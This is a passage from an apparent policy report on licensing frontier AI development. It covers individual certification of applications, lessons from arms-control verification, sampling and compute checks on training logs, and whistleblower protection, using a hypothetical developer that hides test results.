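An applicant that predicts a score of 40% and gets 70% is protected under the second paragraph if it made the required inquiries and disclosed its internal forecasts. A vague prediction gives an applicant no extra protection, because the duties to inquire and disclose still apply. The two-day limit in the third paragraph may be too short for a company with thousands of staff. The NRC's deadline starts when the company identifies the information as significant, which may be well after an engineer first sees it.

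The objection is strongest for informal contact. If every remark to a reviewer has to be complete and accurate, lawyers will attend every call and engineers will stop thinking aloud. That would make it harder for the regulator to learn about the technology, much of which it has to learn from the people it regulates. The duty could be limited to written answers and minuted meetings. Company X's engineers could then speculate freely on the telephone, but nothing they said on those calls would count as disclosure.

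## Choosing who signs, and what they answer for

The duty drafted above binds Company X rather than the people who fill in its application. If the forecast is dishonest, the company pays a fine out of its $60 billion turnover, and the managers who approved the forecast may lose nothing. A licensing law can also require named people to certify the application, which means they sign a statement that it is true and complete and face legal consequences themselves if it isn't.

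Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a general US statute, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government can go to prison for up to five years, whether or not they signed a certificate. It is harder to hold a senior manager responsible if they didn't know the statement was false. In a large company, the person who approves an application has usually read a summary of a summary, and can truthfully say that nobody mentioned the three bad biological-weapons tests. A certificate removes this defence only if it obliges the signer to find out what the tests showed. The signer then has a personal reason to question the people who ran the tests before the application goes in.

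### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The best-known certificates of this kind come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, later told a jury that he hadn't known about the false entries. The jury convicted him anyway, but prosecutors can't count on juries to reject that defence.

Section 302 of the act, as set out in the U.S. Code (2010), requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of companies that file regular reports with the SEC to certify each report. They certify that they have reviewed it, that it contains no untrue statement of material fact and no misleading omission, and that its financial information fairly presents the company's condition. They certify the truth of the contents only "based on" their own knowledge, which would protect an officer who had deliberately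 avoided learning much.

The next part of the certificate closes most of that gap. The officers also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls (the checks and reporting lines behind its figures), designed them so that material information would reach them, and evaluated them within the 90 days before the report. An officer who says nobody told him comes close to admitting that this part was false. The officers must also have told the auditors about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls. The SEC's rule also requires companies to keep and regularly evaluate procedures for capturing the information that their reports must contain, according to *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

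A licensing law could copy the part on controls almost word for word. The part on omissions would need changing, because it repeats the half-truth formula of Rule 10b-5, which doesn't cover pure omissions.

Section 906 is the criminal counterpart. It requires the same two officers to sign a second, shorter certificate with each report that contains financial statements. An officer who signs knowing that the report doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if they do so wilfully. The act doesn't explain the difference between certifying a false report knowingly and doing so wilfully.

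No chief executive can check every figure in a large company, so companies developed sub-certification. The chief executive asks division heads to sign letters about their own figures, and they ask the managers below them to do the same. This makes people at each level look at numbers they might otherwise have passed on unread. It also gives the chief executive signed assurances that could be shown to a jury.

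The first chief executive charged under the act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, including all five finance chiefs who had served under him, and those five testified against him. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had carried out the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later a judge in a civil suit by shareholders found him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

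Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since. It requires proof that the chief executive knew the figures were false, and prosecutors who can prove that can usually prove ordinary fraud too, so the extra charge adds little. The civil provisions are broader. Under section 304, the chief executive and the finance chief must repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares if misconduct forces the company to restate its accounts. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that the misconduct need not be the officers' own. The court also let the SEC sue officers for false section 302 certificates. For people who sign licence applications, the threat of losing a bonus without proof of what they knew may be more credible than the threat of 20 years in prison.

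### Whether certified accounts became more honest

In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the executives of 947 large companies to swear to their recent reports, most of them by 14 August. If investors learned something from the sworn statements, share prices should have moved. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) compared companies whose executives certified with companies whose executives did not, and found no market reaction to certification. Beverly Hirtle (2006) studied about 40 bank holding companies and found that their shares did rise on certification. Both results could be right if banks' accounts are harder for outsiders to judge than other companies' accounts. But both studies show only what investors thought, not whether the accounts were honest.

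Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) used company accounts from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how much managers inflated earnings through accounting choices, such as assuming that fewer customers would fail to pay. This practice grew steadily until 2002 and fell after the act, while managers did more to inflate earnings through real decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions can cost shareholders more, but they don't require anyone to sign a false figure.

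The study can't separate the effect of the signatures from that of other changes in 2002, including a new regulator for auditors and the fear in finance departments after Enron's collapse. The shift in methods is still a warning for licensing, because a manager who has to certify test results can comply by running fewer tests. This is another reason to make a set of tests compulsory.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime and Jes Staley

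The UK has tied personal liability in finance to job descriptions instead of periodic certificates. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager of a bank has a statement of responsibilities, filed with the regulator, listing the parts of the business they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, under what is called the duty of responsibility. The government dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, so the regulator has to prove that they hadn't.

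Public cases against senior managers have been rare. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system, relying on a conduct rule instead of the duty of responsibility. The low number of cases alone doesn't show whether managers behave better because they know which failures will be theirs, or whether regulators find it hard to prove that a manager didn't take reasonable steps.

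The most instructive case for a licensing body concerns a misleading letter. In August 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Barclays for written assurance about any association between the bank or its chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The letter that the bank's chairman sent in reply that October stated that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015" (*Staley v FCA*, Upper Tribunal, 2025).

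By the FCA's account, Staley was going to write the letter himself, but the bank took over after discussions that included his lawyer. He saw a near-final draft, was asked to confirm that the wording was fair and accurate, and said he was comfortable with it. A month after the letter, his former employer JPMorgan told the FCA that it had found documents about his relationship with Epstein, and the FCA compelled it to hand over the emails. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley described Epstein in the emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015.

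Staley argued that the letter was meant only to tell the FCA that neither he nor the bank had known of Epstein's crimes, not to define the friendship. The tribunal rejected his case in June 2025. It found that he knew the contents were inaccurate when he approved them and that he recklessly misled the FCA, according to Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025). Recklessness here means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, so the FCA didn't have to prove that he intended to deceive. The tribunal also found that he had a motive to play down the relationship and no reason at the time to expect the emails to come out.

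The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) bans Staley from senior management roles in regulated financial firms and fines him £1,107,306.92. The FCA had sought a fine of £1.8 million, but the tribunal reduced it because Barclays had meanwhile withheld deferred shares he might have received.

Staley approved the letter but didn't sign it, and the UK conduct rules still applied to him. A licensing law should also cover people who approve a statement without signing it. Otherwise, Company X's researchers could supply the wording and a chairman who knows nothing could sign it. One of the rules Staley broke requires senior managers to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, even if nobody asks, so it covers pure omissions too.

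The case is less encouraging about speed and detection. The final notice came five years and nine months after the letter, and the key evidence came from the email archive of another company, JPMorgan. A licensing body will seldom have a comparable source of evidence.

Regulators can also pursue individuals over a company's public statements. Earlier in June 2025, the Upper Tribunal decided *Craig Francis Donaldson and David Thomas Arden v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), a case about two former heads of Metro Bank and a trading update with incorrect figures for risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs. The main issue was whether the two had been "knowingly concerned" in the bank's breach, a test that is harder for a regulator to meet than the duty of responsibility because it depends on what each person knew. The tribunal reduced their penalties.

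The government is now cutting back parts of the regime. Under the Certification Regime, which is one part of it, firms certify every year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. This certification is separate from signing filings. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that firms with many such staff carried out thousands of assessments, and that several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality. Most complaints came from firms that would save money from the cuts, and a small minority of respondents argued that the certificates reinforce accountability below the top.

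The Treasury intends to remove the Certification Regime from statute and repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities, leaving both to the regulators' rules. It wants to halve the burden of the whole regime. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026), most of the FCA's first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. The larger changes need legislation, and Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) describes the bill announced in the King's Speech that May. The government is keeping senior managers personally responsible. This experience suggests that a licence should require a few people to sign statements about specific facts, rather than require a yearly certificate for everyone.

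### Davis-Besse and blame below the top

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of reactors of its type about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid, and wanted inspections by the end of the year. The operator, a FirstEnergy subsidiary, preferred to wait for a shutdown planned for spring 2002. Its letters overstated how thoroughly past inspections had covered the lid, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. In March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressure.

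In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged engineering manager David Geisen, systems engineer Andrew Siemaszko, and a contractor who had helped with the letters. Juries acquitted the contractor and convicted the two employees, who received probation and fines of a few thousand dollars. A vice president had signed the letters, but prosecutors charged nobody above Geisen. The NRC had also banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years. Although a jury had convicted him, an NRC licensing board overturned the ban in 2009 because it was not persuaded that he had known the statements were false.

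HealthSouth and Boeing follow a similar pattern. Five HealthSouth finance chiefs pleaded guilty while Scrushy went free, and the only person prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX was a pilot, whom the jury acquitted. Staley is the exception, and his case concerned facts about his own life that no subordinate could have hidden from him. Four famous cases don't prove a rule, but we can expect one because the people who draft a statement leave emails and early versions as evidence, while their superiors leave only a signature and their recollection.

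Some offences avoid this by not requiring proof of knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain because rats had got into a company warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to fix the problem and hadn't. His fine was $250. The Court left a defence for an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation. A law of this kind can reliably reach senior executives as long as the penalties are modest, since few people would accept prison for a subordinate's mistake.

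### Experiments on oaths

Signing might also make people more honest by reminding them of their principles, whatever the legal consequences. The best-known evidence was a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and three colleagues, which claimed that people lie less if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 37% of those who signed first overstated their results on a puzzle task, against 79% of those who signed last. A field experiment with a car insurer appeared to show that customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles.

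In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that signing first had no benefit in five variations on the experiment, with 4,559 people in total, or in a close repeat of the original, with 1,235. A year later the three researchers who run the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data in the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted it. A licensing body therefore has no good evidence for moving the signature to the front page.

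The wording of an oath may matter more. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US, using a game in which participants could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten oaths raised honest reporting by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best.

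The study is large and careful, but its participants were anonymous, played for small sums and acted alone. Company X's executives would have $500 million at stake, and colleagues and lawyers to help them justify their answer. A well-worded oath is easy enough to include anyway, but most of a certificate's benefit has to come from what the signer must do before signing.

### Signatures in the FRONTIER Act

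The FRONTIER Act requires more of outsiders than of the company's leaders. Under the July U.S. House text, very large developers must hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed assessor that reports at least every six months. The assessor's lead partner must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the assessor was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. The lead auditor who checks a developer's compliance with its own safety framework must also sign the results.

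The bill does not require a developer's executives to certify anything. The developer must name three contact people, one of them responsible for receiving inquiries, and the auditor must examine whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its framework. A company that misrepresents something material in its reply to an assessment faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill's only criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison, is for wilfully breaking an emergency order.

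The assessor's certificate is also weaker than it looks. The bill forbids assessors from knowingly misrepresenting anything material but sets no fine for doing so, so an assessor mainly risks losing its licence. It is also immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. And a partner can certify only what the developer let the assessor see. The text is still changing, so lawmakers could add a certificate for executives like the one in Jayapal's charter proposal.

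### Who would sign for Company X

The licensing law should require signatures based on what people control, not their job titles, because a company can give anyone an impressive title. For each part of the application, the signer should be the most senior person who directs that work day to day. The chief executive should sign for the whole application.

| Signer | What this person certifies | What this person must have done first |
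|---|---|---|
| Executive who allocates the chips | Total planned compute, the weights the run starts from, and any plan to continue training | Checked the figure against the approved budget and the utilisation measured on earlier runs; asked the research leads in writing about later training |
| Leader of the training run | The capability forecast is this person's honest expectation, and every internal forecast is attached | Collected written estimates from the people who will train and test the model; searched a year of board and investor papers |
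| Head of testing | Every result is listed, and every "We have not run this test" is true | Compared the list with the access logs; asked each team about exploratory tests and internal models |
| Head of safeguards and security | Measures described as in use are in use, and known failures are listed | Had people outside the team test them in the last 90 days; read the incident log |
| Chief executive | The application is complete, and the company's procedures bring relevant facts to the signers | Questioned each signer separately; read every recorded disagreement; evaluated the procedures in the last 90 days |

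The forecast needs its own wording. The leader of the training run might sign this:

> I expect this model to perform as described here. I asked the people who will train and test it for their own estimates, and I have attached those that differ from mine. I know of no other forecast that the company has used to plan this run.

If the researchers expected much more than "moderate gains in coding", someone asked to sign that claim on those terms would have to attach the researchers' estimates, lie in a sentence that investigators can check, or refuse. Refusals are useful information, so the company should have to report any refusal to sign and any change of signer in the six months before filing. It should also have to let a signer attach a note of disagreement.

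Company X would face the same problem with the divided run. An executive who knew about the second part could not truthfully certify the first part's compute as the project's total. If only the research leads knew, they would have to answer a written question about it, and a false answer would be traceable to whoever gave it. The compute notice for runs above half the threshold should also be signed, since Company X might file nothing else for the first part.

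A signer who did the work in the right-hand column and recorded the answers should have a defence if someone below them lied. Without one, sensible engineers would refuse the job, and the company would appoint someone less careful. The defence brings back some of the trouble with sub-certification, since a file of written answers protects the people at the top. It is harder to abuse if signers must ask specific questions and compare the answers with logs, and if they lose the defence when they ignore an obvious warning.

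Penalties should rise with the signer's fault. A signer who skipped the required work could lose the bonus tied to the run and the right to sign later applications, even without knowing that anything was false. A signer who knew of a falsehood could face prosecution and debarment, a sanction the US drug regulator uses against people as well as companies. The company should not be allowed to pay the signer's fine. The FCA's rules already forbid firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff.

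Suppose Company X's head of testing asks every team for its results, but one engineer hides the three biological-weapons tests with bad results, and the access logs have been altered to match. The company has still breached its duty by filing an incomplete application. The engineer has lied and can be prosecuted for it. The head of testing has a good defence, but would have none if the logs had shown twenty tests and nobody had compared them with the seventeen in the application.

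## Checking a declaration against other evidence

If an engineer at Company X hides three bad test results and alters the access logs to match, an inspector who reads only the company's files will find nothing wrong. The licensing body needs evidence that the applicant doesn't control. Arms-control inspectors have worked this way for decades, comparing a state's declaration of what it has with samples, suppliers' records and what they see on site.

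A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves out nothing that should have been declared. An inspector can test correctness by visiting a declared site and measuring what is there. Completeness is much harder to test, because a missing item could be anywhere and finding nothing at one site is little evidence about the next. Company X's seventeen good biological-weapons results would pass any test of correctness. North Korea, Iraq and Syria all filed declarations that were false mostly because of what they left out, and each falsehood was discovered in a different way.

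### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, took effect in April 1992. In its initial report, filed on 4 May, North Korea stated that it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. It showed inspectors the plutonium and the liquid waste. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what followed.

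The inspectors took samples. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so a laboratory can compare it with the operator's declared history. One isotope also decays at a known rate into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium shows roughly when someone last separated the plutonium. By July the results showed that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste that supposedly came from the same batch. If the plutonium and waste came from different batches, there had to be more of both somewhere else.

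The samples couldn't show how much material North Korea had left undeclared, and the agency told it that the amount might be "grams or kilograms". To find out, the agency asked to inspect two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control, but later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused a second visit, objecting that the site was military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party.

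In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, eleven months after the initial report, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance. The board didn't have to prove that hidden plutonium existed, because North Korea had broken its agreement by refusing access. A licensing law should likewise treat refusing access as a breach in itself. The licensing body can also withhold the licence until the applicant lets inspectors in, which is a power the agency lacked.

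### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme, parts of which lay close to research sites that the IAEA was already inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). The agency had mostly been checking the material that Iraq declared, rather than whether the declaration was complete. It has since sought wider access and information, chiefly through an additional protocol, adopted in 1997, that states may choose to sign.

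The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and created a commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq had to submit a "full, final and complete disclosure" of each programme. For four years it claimed to have done only limited biological research. UNSCOM learned from Iraq's foreign suppliers that the country had imported far more of the nutrient used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need, with about 17 tonnes unaccounted for. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons, and it repeated the denial in a new full disclosure in early August.

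Days later, General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that on 17 August Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for the concealment. Three days later, they led inspectors to a farm said to belong to his family, where more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes held documents on every category of weapon, according to the IAEA.

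UNSCOM had used suppliers' records to extract Iraq's first admission before Kamel defected, although people often credit his defection with exposing the programme. Iraq made further admissions in August, before UNSCOM's chairman had spoken to Kamel, because someone who knew the truth was now free to tell it. Much of what whistleblowers can do for a licensing body is to prompt admissions in this way.

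In one false entry, Iraq declared in 1992 that it had destroyed 89 missiles without inspectors present, when the true number was 83. It had inflated the figure to conceal that it was making its own missile engines. Destroying the weapons in secret also made every other quantity hard to verify, and in January 1999 the UN commission still couldn't draw up an account of the biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. Iraq's claim to have destroyed them had been largely true, but it had no reliable way to prove this and had a record of lying.

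An AI developer that claims to have abandoned a training run and deleted the weights could end up in the same position. It can avoid this by keeping the run's logs and letting an inspector witness the deletion.

### Syria's missing weapons

Until 2013 Syria denied having chemical weapons. After a sarin attack in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which were destroyed abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, so the operation had succeeded if judged only against the declaration.

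The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts 20 amendments to Syria's chemical weapons declaration by October 2024. OPCW assessors had identified 26 issues with it since 2014 and resolved only seven. The strongest evidence that the declaration was incomplete came from chemical attacks. Chemical weapons "can only be used if they are possessed", as Arias (2024) said in *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias*. By then, investigators had attributed nine chemical attacks to Syria's armed forces. In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, but Syria declared nothing.

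Inspectors could therefore show that the declaration was incomplete without being able to find the missing items. Access became possible only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, but the organisation now had information about more than 100 others. In May 2026, more than twelve years after the original declaration, its team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

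In June Syria's new government expanded the declaration to include a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty munitions. Two months later the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In September Russia told the Security Council that the OPCW had dragged the matter out for political reasons, according to an unofficial transcript in the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). That complaint is hard to reconcile with the finds in May.

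A government may be unable to make an accurate declaration even if it wants to. Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents by October, but its foreign minister said the old government had hidden or destroyed others, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Another 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could examine them. Syria's OPCW ambassador told Arms Control Today that he doesn't expect a "100-percent accurate declaration" (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

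Licensing bodies have a reason to require good records from the first day of a training run, because a new chief executive who wants to correct an old application will have little evidence to work from if the company never kept the logs.

### How many records to check

Checking correctness is partly a matter of arithmetic, since inspectors rarely have time to check every record. Suppose a training log has N segments, of which d are false, and inspectors check n of them at random. Each false segment escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the licensing body accepts a risk b of missing them all, it needs about

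n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

checks. The IAEA plans inspections with formulas of this kind. For 1,000 segments and a 5% risk of missing every false one, the results are:

| False segments out of 1,000 | Checks needed if every check works | Checks needed if a check spots a false segment half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 30 | about 60 |
| 20 | about 140 | about 280 |
| 5 | about 450 | about 900 |
| 1 | 950 | Not achievable: checking all 1,000 gives only a 50% chance |

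The body therefore has to decide how small a falsehood it needs to catch. In nuclear inspections the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. In the AI example the natural quantity is the number of operations a company would have to hide to bring a run below the threshold. Company X would have to hide 0.3 × 10^26 of its run's 1.3 × 10^26 operations to escape the licence. If each false segment in its log hid all of that segment's work, about 231 of 1,000 equal segments would be false, and around a dozen checks would very probably find one. If the company instead understated every segment a little, a few precise checks would be enough.

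A precise check may take a lot of compute. An inspector can take the weights saved at the start of a segment of the training run, repeat the logged computation, and see whether it produces the weights saved at the end. A dozen such checks would add about 1.2% to the run's compute, but 140 would add 14%, which few developers would accept. To detect small falsehoods, inspectors would have to repeat only part of each segment or compare the log with records that take less compute to check, such as electricity readings.

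The applicant should also deposit a digital fingerprint of the whole log before inspectors choose their sample. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors can then check that they are sampling the log as the company filed it. Fingerprints would also help with Company X's divided run. If the fingerprint of the weights at the end of the first part matches the one at the start of the second, the two parts belong to one run.

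None of this detects a segment missing from the log or a test missing from the application. The applicant supplies the formula's N, so somebody has to establish N from another source.

### Records outside the applicant's control

Nuclear inspectors check declarations partly by comparing totals. The material that entered a plant should equal what left plus what is still there. A licensing body could use other organisations' records to compare the chips a company owns or rents with the work those chips did.

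| Record and holder | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and deliveries (chip makers, distributors, customs) | How many chips the company bought | Where the chips are now and what they computed |
| Electricity use (utilities, grid operators) | Whether a site runs far more hardware than declared | Which model the hardware trained |
| Cloud bills (companies that rent out computing) | Chip-hours by customer and date | How efficiently the customer used them |
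| Budgets and presentations (investors, lenders) | Planned spending, and plans to continue training | Whether the company exaggerated |
| Testimony (present and former staff, contractors) | Tests, incidents and projects missing from the application | Whether the witness is right |

In the earlier example, Company X declares 50,000 chips but has 80,000. Sales records are the obvious place to look, as they were with Iraq's bacterial nutrient. Electricity use is a second check. A leading AI chip of recent years, with its share of servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the extra 30,000 chips would add about 42 megawatts. A utility would easily notice that, and satellite images might show the additional cooling equipment. Electricity use would be much less help in detecting the understated utilisation described earlier (38% instead of 50%), because a chip waiting for data still draws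 a good deal of power.

If Company X rented its chips, the cloud provider's invoices would also connect the two parts of the run. With the chips and utilisation from the earlier example, the first part needs about 45 million chip-hours and the second about 28 million, and both would appear on the invoices whatever Company X called the projects.

These sources work best inside one country with good records. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because nobody keeps a reliable count. An international licensing body would struggle to confirm that declarations were complete, as the OPCW did in Syria, at least until chip makers track their products after sale.

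### What verification research offers

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct way to check AI declarations. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were processing, and developers would keep enough information about each run to prove how those weights were produced. Regulators would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unrecorded stock. Inspectors could then sample chips instead of logs, which would help them find undeclared runs because those runs would also leave traces on the chips.

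In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

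Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that the best technical solutions aren't available, but that physical access, such as data-centre inspections, can often substitute for them. A licensing body could start now with sales records, site visits, interviews and supervised reading of logs. These methods need more staff and expose more company secrets than a tamper-proof chip would. Inspectors could reduce that exposure by working on the company's premises and taking away only their findings.

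Checking a computation by repeating it is also difficult, because the same work on the same chips can give slightly different results. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy given the same random choices, to separate harmless differences from real ones. The method applies to trained models answering requests. Repeating segments of a large training run across thousands of chips without exposing the data is still a research problem.

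Checking planned compute and hardware is fairly practical for a licensing body today, but checking the course of a run depends heavily on the company's own logs. Test results are even harder to check, because a bad result can be stored on one laptop and use almost no electricity, so it will probably come to light only if someone reveals it.

### How frauds come to light

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. No single group exposed most of the frauds, so a licensing body shouldn't rely on one kind of evidence.

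Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where the law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered, employees brought 41% of the fraud cases to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Most of the employees whose names became public said they lost their jobs or responsibilities afterwards.

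These are only the frauds that somebody found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three researchers, estimated that about one in three comes to light. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients received unusually close scrutiny, and the paper compared how much fraud emerged at those companies with how much emerged elsewhere. Company X's assumed 20% chance of being caught is therefore low but not absurd.

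### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers some of the protection that Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Developers may not retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee who made the report monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

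The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes someone who tests Company X's models for biological-weapons risk, but not an engineer who schedules the chips and notices that the second "project" starts from the weights of the first. California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer, because it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law, but a contractor might have neither protection. A licensing law should cover anyone who learns of a false statement through their work, including contractors and former staff. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers both groups, and it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

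SB 53 does not reward whistleblowers, but US securities law does. Since 2010, the SEC has had to pay 10% to 30% of the money collected to people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They can report anonymously through a lawyer. The largest known award, in 2023, was $279 million. At the same rates, an engineer at Company X whose information led to a $100 million fine could receive $10 million to $30 million, which would make up for a lost career in a way that a right to sue would not.

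Rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than half of them. A witness can also lie convincingly. An Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" invented mobile biological weapons laboratories that became part of the American case for war in 2003. Information from Hussein Kamel, an earlier Iraqi defector, was useful because inspectors could compare it with documents. A licensing body should use a tip to decide which logs to read and which rooms to visit, and penalise the applicant only for what it finds there.

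Companies can also silence staff by contract. In 2024 journalists reported that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency, and a licensing law needs an equivalent rule for contact with the licensing body.

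### Whistleblowers abroad

Whistleblowers abroad can get rewards under American law more easily than protection from retaliation. In 2014 the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million to somebody living outside the United States. The same year, in *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens*, a federal appeals court ruled that the ban on retaliation in the law that authorises these awards didn't protect a Taiwanese employee of Siemens in China who had reported suspected corruption there, although the SEC could have paid him for a successful tip.

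An international licensing body would face this problem in every member state. A researcher in a country that treats AI development as a state secret might go to prison for telling an inspector about an undeclared run. The body could accept anonymous reports, interview staff without their managers present, and ask member states to offer visas to witnesses at risk. But it couldn't stop a prosecution, which depends on the state's own law. Kamel was safe in Jordan, but he went back to Iraq in February 1996 after the government promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

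## Handling a false application: the FDA after the generic drug scandal

Once an inspector or whistleblower shows that one of Company X's statements is false, the licensing body has to decide how much of the rest to believe. A testing team that hid three bad results from this application may also have prepared the previous one. The FDA faced this problem around 1990, when it learned that makers of generic drugs had filed false data and bribed some of its reviewers. It responded with the Application Integrity Policy, under which it stops reviewing a company's applications until it can trust the company's data again.

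### The scandal

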